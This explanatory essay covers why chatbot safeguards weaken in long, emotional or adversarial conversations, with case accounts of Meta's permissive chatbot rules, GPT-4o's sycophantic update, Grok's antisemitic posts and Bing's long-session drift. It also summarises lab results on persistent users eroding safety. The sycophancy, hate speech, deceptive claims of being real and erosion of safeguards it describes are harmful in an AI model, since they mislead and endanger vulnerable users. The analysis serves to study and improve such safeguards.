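# Why chatbot guardrails fail in long and emotional conversations, and how humanlike design affects users and responsibility

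## How chatbot guardrails work and what anthropomorphism means

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from a vast body of human writing to predict how a text will continue. The companies that offer chatbots add guardrails, a term for any measure meant to keep a chatbot within its intended behaviour. A guardrail can be part of the model's training, its written instructions, or a separate program that checks the conversation.

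Guardrails sometimes fail. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. A person in distress may well write to a chatbot for hours, and the chatbot answers warmly and in the first person. The outcome depends on both the guardrails and what the person believes the chatbot is. This is why anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human, matters here.

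### From message to reply

In an invented example, a woman has been writing to a general-purpose chatbot for two hours. Near the start, she wrote that she saw no reason to go on, and the chatbot replied with sympathy and a helpline number. The conversation then moved to her job, her landlord and a film she likes. Now she types, "Can you help me write a goodbye letter to my sister?" The sister may be moving to Canada, or the letter may be a suicide note.

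The chatbot's software combines each new user message with other text before sending it to the language model. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, comes first. All the earlier turns follow (a turn is one message from the user or one reply from the chatbot), and the new message comes last. This combined text is the context, which the model processes before it writes its next reply.

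The software also labels each part by its source. OpenAI (2024) used "platform" for its own messages, "developer" for those of the business that builds a product on the model, and "user" for the person typing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains a "chain of command" for when instructions conflict. The model has to learn that order in training, and recent models have learned it well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a success rate of 99.99% on tests of whether the model keeps to it. But those tests concern users who try to override an instruction, and the woman is just asking for help with a letter.

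*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a chatbot generates a reply one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The language model computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete.

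Because the model picks each token partly at random, the same message can get a good reply one time and a poor one the next. The context also grows as the conversation continues, but the system prompt stays the same length. After two hours, the operator's instructions may be a small part of the model's input. The rest is conversation, much of it the chatbot's own earlier replies.

### What each layer can catch

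The innermost layer is post-training. A base model, which has only been trained to predict general text, continues any text in the same style and tone, pleasant or not. Post-training turns it into a helpful assistant with particular manners and limits. Anthropic said in December 2025 that it rewards the model during training for appropriate answers. It bases its standard for "appropriate" partly on people's feedback and partly on data it generates to fit the character it wants Claude to have. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift to supportive language. In the example, this kind of training produced the helpline number.

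Post-training can cover situations that nobody wrote a rule for, because the model generalises from its training examples. Generalising also means that the model learns tendencies, which can vary a good deal with the setting. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that carried a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 56% of scenarios that ran over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.6% and 86% (Anthropic has released newer models since). Length alone does not explain the gap, because the multi-turn test also assessed such things as whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. Still, the two models would have looked nearly equal on the single-message scores alone.

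The system prompt is much easier to change than the training. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 with the one before it. Under the new prompt, the model should keep answers brief and refuse requests for lyrics, and when asked about illegal drugs, it may describe the signs of an overdose but not give doses. According to an AI-written summary that Willison reproduces, the new version drops some rules against fostering dependency, such as one against inviting the user to keep talking. Willison also questioned the model and concluded that Anthropic adds unpublished instructions depending on the session, so outsiders cannot fully inspect the system prompt.

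A system prompt can compensate for weak training. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 had got worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that it had largely dealt with such problems by updating the system prompt on its own site, claude.ai. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two 5.1 models likewise credits the safety instructions in that prompt with better handling of harmful requests, in single messages and over several turns. But businesses that build their own products on the same models write their own system prompts, so they don't automatically get this fix. An instruction to watch for veiled farewells would also reach the model as text in the same context as two hours of conversation, and whether the model followed it would depend entirely on its training.

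Other guardrails are separate programs around the model. One is a router, which acts before the reply. ChatGPT's router analyses each prompt and picks the model that should answer it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews new safety features for ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The next month, it reported that it was re-routing such conversations to safer models and reminding users to take breaks in long sessions.

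A classifier is a small model that sorts text into categories, such as "possible self-harm" and "no concern". Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several that run during a conversation. When one flags a problem, the software can add instructions to Claude's system prompt or, in a narrow set of cases, stop Claude from answering. Another classifier on Claude.ai shows a banner with helplines. OpenAI also uses classifiers to block replies that go against the model's safety training.

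Whether a classifier flags the letter to the sister depends largely on how much text it receives. A turn-level safeguard, which judges each message alone, should correctly find nothing wrong with that message. A conversation-level safeguard also receives the earlier expressions of despair, but it must still turn a score into a yes or a no at some threshold. OpenAI has acknowledged that content slipped past its filters, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was. A lower threshold would catch more, but it would also show a crisis banner to people who are simply writing to a sister who is moving to Canada.

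Monitoring starts after the chatbot's reply has gone out, so it cannot take the reply back. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag accounts and conversations, and trained reviewers who read the flagged material in context because the automated signals may miss intent or nuance. The company can ban the user, and it notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the parent may get a warning about signs of acute distress. The woman in the example is an adult and a danger only to herself. In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and in April 2026 it was still preparing a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

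Suppose instead that she closes the window and asks for the letter the next morning in a new chat. The model no longer receives the messages that showed her despair, so it cannot respond to them, however well it was trained. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy called safety summaries. These are short factual notes about earlier warning signs, written by a model trained for the purpose, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and they are distinct from the ordinary memory that personalises replies. As of May 2026 this work covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it would not have covered a user's slowly growing delusion.

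Companies sensibly stack these layers so that one may catch what another misses, but the layers are less independent than they seem. Post-training and the system prompt both work through one model reading one context, so a conversation that leads the model away from its intended behavior can weaken both. Classifiers run outside the conversation, but they have to interpret the same ambiguous messages. If the woman has sounded cheerful for the past hour, her tone misleads every layer.

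### Role play

Shanahan and colleagues propose an explanation for how a conversation can lead a model away from its intended behavior. A language model learns from novels, screenplays, interviews and biographies, which contain the speech of many characters. The hidden prompt at the start of the context introduces another character, a helpful assistant, and the most plausible way to continue the text is with something that character would say. On this account, the chatbot is playing a role, and its persona is the character it presents in its replies.

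The prompt gives only a short sketch of the character, though, and the conversation extends or overwrites it turn by turn. A user can bring out a quite different character without trying to. Shanahan and colleagues mention Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which professed love for a user in February 2023. The love triangle is a stock plot, so the model had plenty of material for playing a rejected lover. Similarly, the woman's two hours of confidences could come to resemble a correspondence between close friends, and a close friend would probably help with the letter. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for a model's movement away from its trained assistant persona during a conversation.

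Shanahan and colleagues point out that comparing a chatbot to an actor who has learned one part is slightly misleading. At any moment the text so far fits many characters, and they describe the chatbot as keeping all of these in play, some more likely than others. They compare this to the game of 20 questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and then regenerates the reply that reveals the answer, the new reply will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because the chatbot never settled on one. Similarly, an hour of careful replies makes further careful replies more likely, but it doesn't fix the chatbot in the role of a careful assistant.

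This account describes base models, so it is weakest for the chatbots that people actually use, which have been trained further. Shanahan and colleagues call the effect of that later training unclear. Post-training may fix a persona much more firmly than a prompt does, while adding faults such as sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Some evidence suggests that the pull toward consistency with earlier text survives post-training. Anthropic took real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, which older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, and had newer models continue from the middle. Anthropic explains that a model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 36% of these cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 91%. These figures suggest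 that better training helps a great deal, but Anthropic did not report a matching run with good earlier replies, so they cannot show how much of the difficulty came from the pull of consistency and how much from the conversations themselves.

### Anthropomorphism, humanlike design and ELIZA

People can also describe a chatbot that writes "I love you" as playing a role, without assuming that anyone is there who loves them. Most users do not think this way, and doing so takes some effort.

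*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes anthropomorphism from humanlike design. Anthropomorphism is an interpretation the user makes, while humanlike design is the set of product features that invite it. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of these features, including names, voices, emojis, the pronoun "I" and phrases like "I understand" or "I feel". Either can occur without the other. In a classic experiment that Freire and colleagues cite, people watched simple geometric shapes move and saw pursuit, fear and escape. Someone may also use a chatbot with a name and a soothing voice exactly as they would use a search box. The distinction matters for responsibility because a company can change its product's wording but cannot directly control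 what a user believes.

Freire and colleagues define humanlike design as deliberate, which describes a chatbot's name or voice better than the sentences it generates. Shanahan and colleagues observe that nearly all the characters who say "I" in a model's training text are human, and these characters speak of their hopes and fears. A chatbot may therefore claim to have a feeling even though no designer asked it to. It still seems fair to count such claims as part of the product, because the company can train the model not to make them.

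People responded socially to computer programs long before modern chatbots. Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the first chatbot and named it ELIZA. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explains the method with the example of a foreigner who catches only the words "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" and, wishing to seem interested, asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" ELIZA did the same by following rules. It scanned the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a template, swapped "I" and "you" where necessary, and joined the pieces with a stock phrase. If it found no keyword, it could reply with a remark such as "Please go on".

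Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If you tell a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", you assume there is a purpose behind the answer. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and they also supplied the insight and background knowledge that the program seemed to have. Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. According to IEEE Spectrum's history of the program, people demanded privacy to confide in it.

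These are anecdotes. Weizenbaum did not say how many subjects there were, and he asked what experimental design would make the observation more rigorous. The anecdotes do show that a very simple program can be enough to produce what researchers now call the ELIZA effect, in which users read more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify. Knowing that the program is a machine does not always prevent this. Ferrario and colleagues cite a line of research in which people applied social habits to computers despite knowing what they were.

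ELIZA discarded almost everything the user typed, so a long conversation could hardly change how it behaved. A present-day chatbot keeps the conversation in its context and fits each reply to it. Freire and colleagues suggest that this sort of improvement could strengthen the ELIZA effect. If the woman in the example comes to feel that something understands her, she will probably write more, and more intimately, and all of it goes into the context for the next reply.

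## Public failures and how the companies explained them

Outsiders can rarely tell from a chatbot's bad reply what caused it. The company has a better chance because it has the training records, instructions and logs. Since 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Meta have all publicly explained why a chatbot misbehaved or why their own rules allowed it to, and they have blamed different causes.

A chatbot can misbehave because of a bad specification, bad training, bad instructions or a decline during the conversation. With a bad specification, the company's own rules allow the behavior, so the chatbot is working as designed. With bad training, the rules are sound but the training rewarded something else. Bad instructions are text that the company adds to the context and that steers an otherwise acceptable model wrong. In a decline, the chatbot keeps to its limits at first and goes past them later,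 although nobody has changed the rules, the model or the instructions. These causes need different repairs. A company can delete a bad instruction in minutes, but training the model to follow a bad rule more closely makes things worse.

### Rules that allowed the conduct

In August 2025 the news agency Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the story, the standards covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. They permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and marked as acceptable a reply praising an eight-year-old's body. But they barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering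 staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz explained that employees and contractors consulted the document when they judged the model's replies. It described replies that Meta would tolerate rather than ideal ones. If a reply counted as acceptable, the people training the model had no reason to correct it. A classifier built to the same standards would also have let it through, so a child would have received the reply even if every guardrail had worked perfectly.

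Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policies, which prohibit sexualised role play between adults and minors. That would make the fault a drafting error, but it is hard to see it as a small one, because the standards were strict and specific elsewhere. If a user asked for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift, for example, they suggested an image of her holding an enormous fish. US senator Edward Markey objected that the document kept using children in its examples, although Meta purportedly bars children from its platforms. According to Common Dreams, current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected an emphasis on engagement, and two of them said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

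A lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general later made internal Meta documents public. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that, according to the documents, Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companion chatbots despite safety staff's warnings that the bots were capable of sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that he allegedly opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls. Meta disputes these accounts, and in IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*, Stone calls the state's portrayal inaccurate and selective. New Mexico has since won $942 million in the case, but the findings in the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) concern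 the design of the social platforms, so they don't settle what Meta's leaders intended for the chatbots.

Meta first deleted the passages after Reuters asked about them. Hawley (2025), another US senator, criticized that timing in a letter demanding the company's records. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had flagged. It then changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers, as well as conversations about self-harm, The Decoder (2025) reported. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would block teenagers from using its chatbot characters until a new version with parental controls was ready, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*. Teenagers kept access to the general Meta AI assistant. Better wording alone would not have been enough, because Meta enforced its policies on minors inconsistently, as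 Stone had admitted.

Horwitz also reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in New Jersey who had lost some of his mental abilities after a stroke. He was fatally injured in a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot, which had written that it was real and given him an address in New York. Horwitz told Hendrix that flirting was built into Meta's companion chatbots. If so, this chatbot was also largely the product Meta meant to offer, and his family objected to its design. They thought a chatbot should answer no when someone asks whether it is a real person.

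### Rewards that outweighed the rules

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations at the time, even though the company's written rules discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

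OpenAI's explanation depends on how it trains its models. After a model learns from a broad set of good answers, it writes its own, and OpenAI rates them with several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely. The weight given to each signal can determine which answer is rated highest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 8 for quality and 4 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. The honest reply scores higher overall, by 7.6 to 6.3, if quality makes up 90% of the total, but at 70% the flattering reply scores higher, by 6.9 to 6.8, and training begins to favour flattery without anyone having decided that it should.

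The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. The other changes included fresher data and a different use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a shorter explanation published three days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. These accounts are plausible, but OpenAI did not disclose how the signals were weighted or report a training run without the new one, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the new signal contributed.

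OpenAI was more definite about why it had missed the problem. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but a small group of ordinary users liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just used in training, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well.

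By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, which quickly limited the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. So the failure was in post-training, and the real remedy was to withdraw the updated model. OpenAI also committed to blocking releases over problems with personality and similar behaviour, even when the metrics looked good. In May 2025, its work on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. By October, it had a test set for emotional reliance, which it used to compare two versions of GPT-5 Instant.

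OpenAI's admission that it overruled its own testers is easier to believe because it reflects badly on the company. Restoring the older GPT-4o did not solve everything, and a few months later OpenAI acknowledged instances in which GPT-4o had failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

### A block of old instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has an account on the social network X that replies when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 the account posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Some of this came without any prompting in that direction, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). CBS News reported that when users pointed out that Grok had misidentified a person it was attacking, it acknowledged the error several times but continued making antisemitic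 comments, sometimes in the same conversation.

xAI traced the behaviour to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update changed code that ran before the model, and this code added a block of outdated instructions to what the model received. xAI then ran ablations, in which engineers take out parts of a system to find out which ones matter, and identified three lines as the culprits. One told Grok to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them. The third began, "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". When a thread already contained hate speech, these lines led Grok to go along with it instead of refusing.

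Two of these instructions call for a humanlike manner and a tone that suits the conversation, which many companies want from a chatbot. An instruction to match the user's tone is harmless in a thread about football but works against the guardrails in a thread full of hatred, and whoever wrote it could not know which kind of thread the chatbot would be replying to.

xAI disabled the account at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, some 16 hours after the update. It deleted the instructions, simulated the threads that had set off the bad replies to check that the problem was gone, and promised to publish the new system prompt. It didn't report any retraining, and it stated that the update had affected no other service built on its models. All this fits a fault in the instructions. xAI also described its usual practice of testing the account's system prompt against the range of users found on X. The faulty update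 must have either bypassed those tests or passed them, and xAI did not explain which.

The old lines may not have been the whole cause. PolitiFact, which identifies the model as Grok 3, notes that xAI had also revised Grok's public system prompt over the 4 July holiday weekend. Fortune (2025) reported on the day of the outburst that the new version instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" views that it could substantiate. xAI did not list this change among the causes. The New York Times tested Grok on political questions under successive prompts. According to The Decoder's summary, by 11 July, when the outdated block was gone, xAI's updates had pushed the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The tests did not cover hate speech,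 so they cannot show what caused the posts of 8 July, but they support the claim that a few lines of instruction can change a model's answers within days. They also suggest that a prompt cannot undo everything that the model learned in training.

Musk gave a slightly different explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds more like a training fault. Both explanations could be true, since the instructions told the model to follow the tone of a thread and better training might have kept it from going that far. PolitiFact also lists two earlier episodes from the same year. In February, users discovered that someone had manipulated Grok so that it would not name Musk when asked who spreads misinformation, and in May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted.

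The July posts also affected xAI's next model, Grok 4. It has no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. The old instructions were gone by then, but the model could read the publicity about their effects. Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's notice about the problem, which says that the company adjusted the prompts again.

### Decline during a conversation

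Grok copied the tone of a thread because it had an instruction to do so. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had done something similar in February 2023, but Microsoft did not mention any such instruction in its explanation. Bing, which ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, professed love for a New York Times columnist. It also wrote to a reporter at The Verge that it had controlled its developers' webcams, according to *Bing Unbound*. When a Washington Post reporter who had been questioning Bing revealed that he was a journalist, it replied that it felt "betrayed and angry" (Prakash, 2023).

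Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post that reviewed the first week of testing, reported problems in sessions of 15 or more questions. It said that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. Confusion should grow with the number of questions in the context, even if the user is polite. Imitation could begin early, if the user writes in a strong tone. A long conversation makes imitation worse because the model also tends to stay consistent with its own heated replies.

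Microsoft addressed the problem by keeping conversations short. On 17 February, in a second post headed *The new Bing & Edge*, it announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its answer as one turn. The software cleared the context at the end of each session. Users wanted longer chats back, and within a week Microsoft raised the session cap to six, as announced in *The new Bing and Edge*. By June the limit was 30, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

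A cap of this kind is a guardrail outside the model. It prevents every failure that needs a long conversation, whatever the cause, so its success would not show whether Microsoft was right about confusion or tone. Microsoft's later decision to raise the cap to 30 questions does not settle this either. That is twice the length of the sessions in which the trouble had started. Microsoft had spoken of improving the model in the meantime, but when it raised the cap it did not explain why sessions of 30 questions were now safe.

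In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but might give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages over a long time. The statement came at about the time that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged part in his death. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes the case. OpenAI did not specify which model it meant. GPT-5 had become ChatGPT's default that month, so much of the company's experience with long conversations must have come from GPT-4o and earlier models.

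OpenAI's remark that safety training may "degrade" is misleading if taken literally. A conversation changes the context without altering the trained model, and a new chat starts with all the training intact. The layer that fails is still post-training, in that the model no longer does what it learned to do, but OpenAI did not explain why a long context has this effect or how long a conversation has to be before it occurs.

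One could fairly call this decline a kind of bad training, since a model trained and tested mainly on short exchanges may never learn to keep its limits in long ones. It still deserves its own category because short tests miss it. Testers could have found GPT-4o's flattery in single replies if they had looked for it, but a model that gives a hotline number at the first mention of suicide will pass any test that stops there.

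OpenAI's statement also describes a failure that does not depend on the length of the conversation. In its example, someone who has not slept for two nights feels invincible and enthusiastically says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play, or reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity, and it could do so in its first reply. OpenAI explained that its early measures had prioritized acute self-harm. That points to a gap in the specification or the training, which a cap on conversation length would not fix.

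### How often, and on whose word

Each company explained its own failure, and each had a reason to prefer a cause that was narrow and already fixed. xAI blamed old code and said its model was not at fault, while Meta blamed an error in a document. Outsiders can sometimes check part of these explanations. The New York Times did so by questioning Grok, and the New Mexico lawsuit revealed Meta's internal messages. But outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's April training without the thumbs-up signal, or rerun Bing's longest sessions on the February 2023 model.

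The companies' accounts also give almost no information about how often guardrails fail. Calculating a failure rate requires counts of both failures and conversations. Microsoft came nearest when it reported that about 1% of Bing conversations had 50 or more messages, but that is only the share of long conversations, and it described the failures as "a handful of cases". OpenAI described GPT-4o's lapses in handling delusion and dependency as rare. It also reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer undesirable responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, but it didn't give the rate for either model. A 25% reduction could be a fall from 40 in 100 to 30 in 100, or from 4 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims a further reduction of 65 to 80%.

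The number of public cases doesn't show how often chatbots fail, because these cases came to light in unusual ways. The Times columnist had asked Bing about its inner desires. Grok posts publicly. The GPT-4o update went out to ChatGPT's users within two days, so feedback reached OpenAI almost at once, and Meta's rules became known because a reporter obtained them. When a chatbot goes wrong late in a private conversation, the public doesn't find out unless the user or the family comes forward, and the company may not notice either. Microsoft wrote that its internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate sessions, so it probably had no failure rate to publish in February 2023.

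## Laboratory tests of what conversation length does to a chatbot

Companies have published almost no failure rates, but researchers can measure them in a laboratory by running many conversations and scoring every reply. It helps to know first how much risk a long conversation would carry if the model never got worse.

If every reply fails with the same probability p, regardless of what came before, then n replies all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1%, that chance is about 1% in a conversation of 10 replies and about 39% in one of 500. A longer conversation is therefore more likely to contain a failure even if the model gets no worse as it goes on.

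The formula treats failures as independent, like rolls of a die. They probably cluster, because a bad reply becomes part of the input for the next one. For the same average failure rate, clustering means that failures occur in fewer conversations, with more in each.

If the failure rate also rises during the conversation, the risk grows much faster. If p climbed steadily from 0.1% to 0.5% over those 500 replies, the chance of at least one failure would be about 78%. Long conversations should contain more failures than short ones even if p stays constant, so counting failed conversations cannot show whether p rises. Researchers have to compare the failure rate of single replies early and late in a conversation.

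### A user who keeps asking

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three models that anyone can download: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Each conversation opened with one of two harmful requests, either for medical advice that should come from a clinician or for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing the request, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

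The paper measures length as "depth", which counts the messages of both sides, so depth 11 is the model's 6th reply and depth 101 is its 51st. These are the shares of replies that the classifier labelled safe:

| Model | Request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
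| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The failure rate per reply rose across every row, fastest near the start. On the medical request, Gemma's safe share fell by 47 points over the first six replies and by another 23 over the next 45.

These figures come from many conversations. In the short runs, both sides wrote two alternative messages at every step, giving 2,048 paths by depth 11, and Salmani and Lewis repeated this ten times for each model and request. For the long runs, they sampled 2,500 separate conversations for each.

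The experiment has limits. A single automatic judge decided what was safe, and another judge, or a doctor, might assess the medical advice differently. The models are small and ran without the separate filters a company may add to its product. Each model played both user and assistant, so the simulated user differed from model to model, and a human might press harder or give up sooner. Two requests are too few to show how common the decline is.

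Most importantly, the user kept asking throughout, so by the 51st reply the conversation contained some 50 further messages pursuing the same harmful aim and several replies in which the chatbot had already complied. Salmani and Lewis therefore describe their result as an effect of sustained persistence and make no claim about length alone. Someone in distress who talks to a chatbot all night may never ask for anything forbidden, so these percentages don't apply to that case.

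### Ordinary tasks given in pieces

Models can also do worse over several turns when the user isn't pressuring them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models do well when given in one message and revealed them bit by bit. One school arithmetic problem asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model may already have answered "three hours" and then has to abandon that answer.

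Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The six kinds of task included writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the models received the instructions over several turns instead of all at once. When they received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss.

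A model's average score can fall because it has lost the ability to do a task or because it uses that ability less consistently. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and looked at the spread of the scores. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile, which is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between a good run and a bad one. In an invented example, a model's good and bad runs score 95 and 85 when it gets the whole task at once, and 90 and 40 when it gets the task in pieces. Its aptitude has fallen by only 5 points, but its unreliability has risen from 10 to 50.

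The real results were similar. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could usually still do the task, but whether they succeeded on a given attempt depended heavily on chance. Reducing the randomness in the models' word choice helped only a little. At its least random setting, GPT-4o still had an unreliability of around 30 points over several turns, compared with about 3 when it received the whole task at once. This is because a one-word difference in an early reply can change everything after it.

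These conversations were short, however, and making them longer hardly mattered. Laban and colleagues divided 31 of the tasks into two to eight pieces and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Both models became unreliable with two pieces, and dividing the tasks further made little difference. Neither model did worse on a translation task, where it could handle each new portion of text separately. The trouble seems to come from having to revise an answer as new information arrives, which can happen as early as the second turn.

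### Retests on newer models

Newer models lose less accuracy in conversation. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026). On Python programming, some models lost only 10 to 20%. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same six kinds of task and found that GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Grok scored highest when it received the whole task at once, so the model that does best on a single message is not necessarily the one that loses the least in conversation.

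Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, tested ten models on questions that require several facts, with a search system supplying documents. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the question came in pieces. The models again mainly lost consistency, as unreliability rose by 47% while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. But much of the drop in quality had little to do with conversation, because rewording the question often made the search system fetch worse documents, even when all the pieces arrived together. Without search, the models lost 4 points, 1.5 of them from spreading the question over several turns.

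Their results also show that a model can avoid most of the loss. Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the highest scorer, lost 5.4. But Gemma's answers varied nearly twice as much from run to run. None of these tests covers GPT-6, which OpenAI has since released.

Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability*, came closest to testing length alone. They put the same yes-or-no question at the end of conversations of 1 to 21 user turns and varied what came before it. For three small models, longer conversations were mostly harmless and often improved accuracy. But when conversations nudged Qwen2.5-7B toward the wrong answer, it became less accurate as they got longer, and it answered less often that it didn't know. The other two models did not lose accuracy in these conversations.

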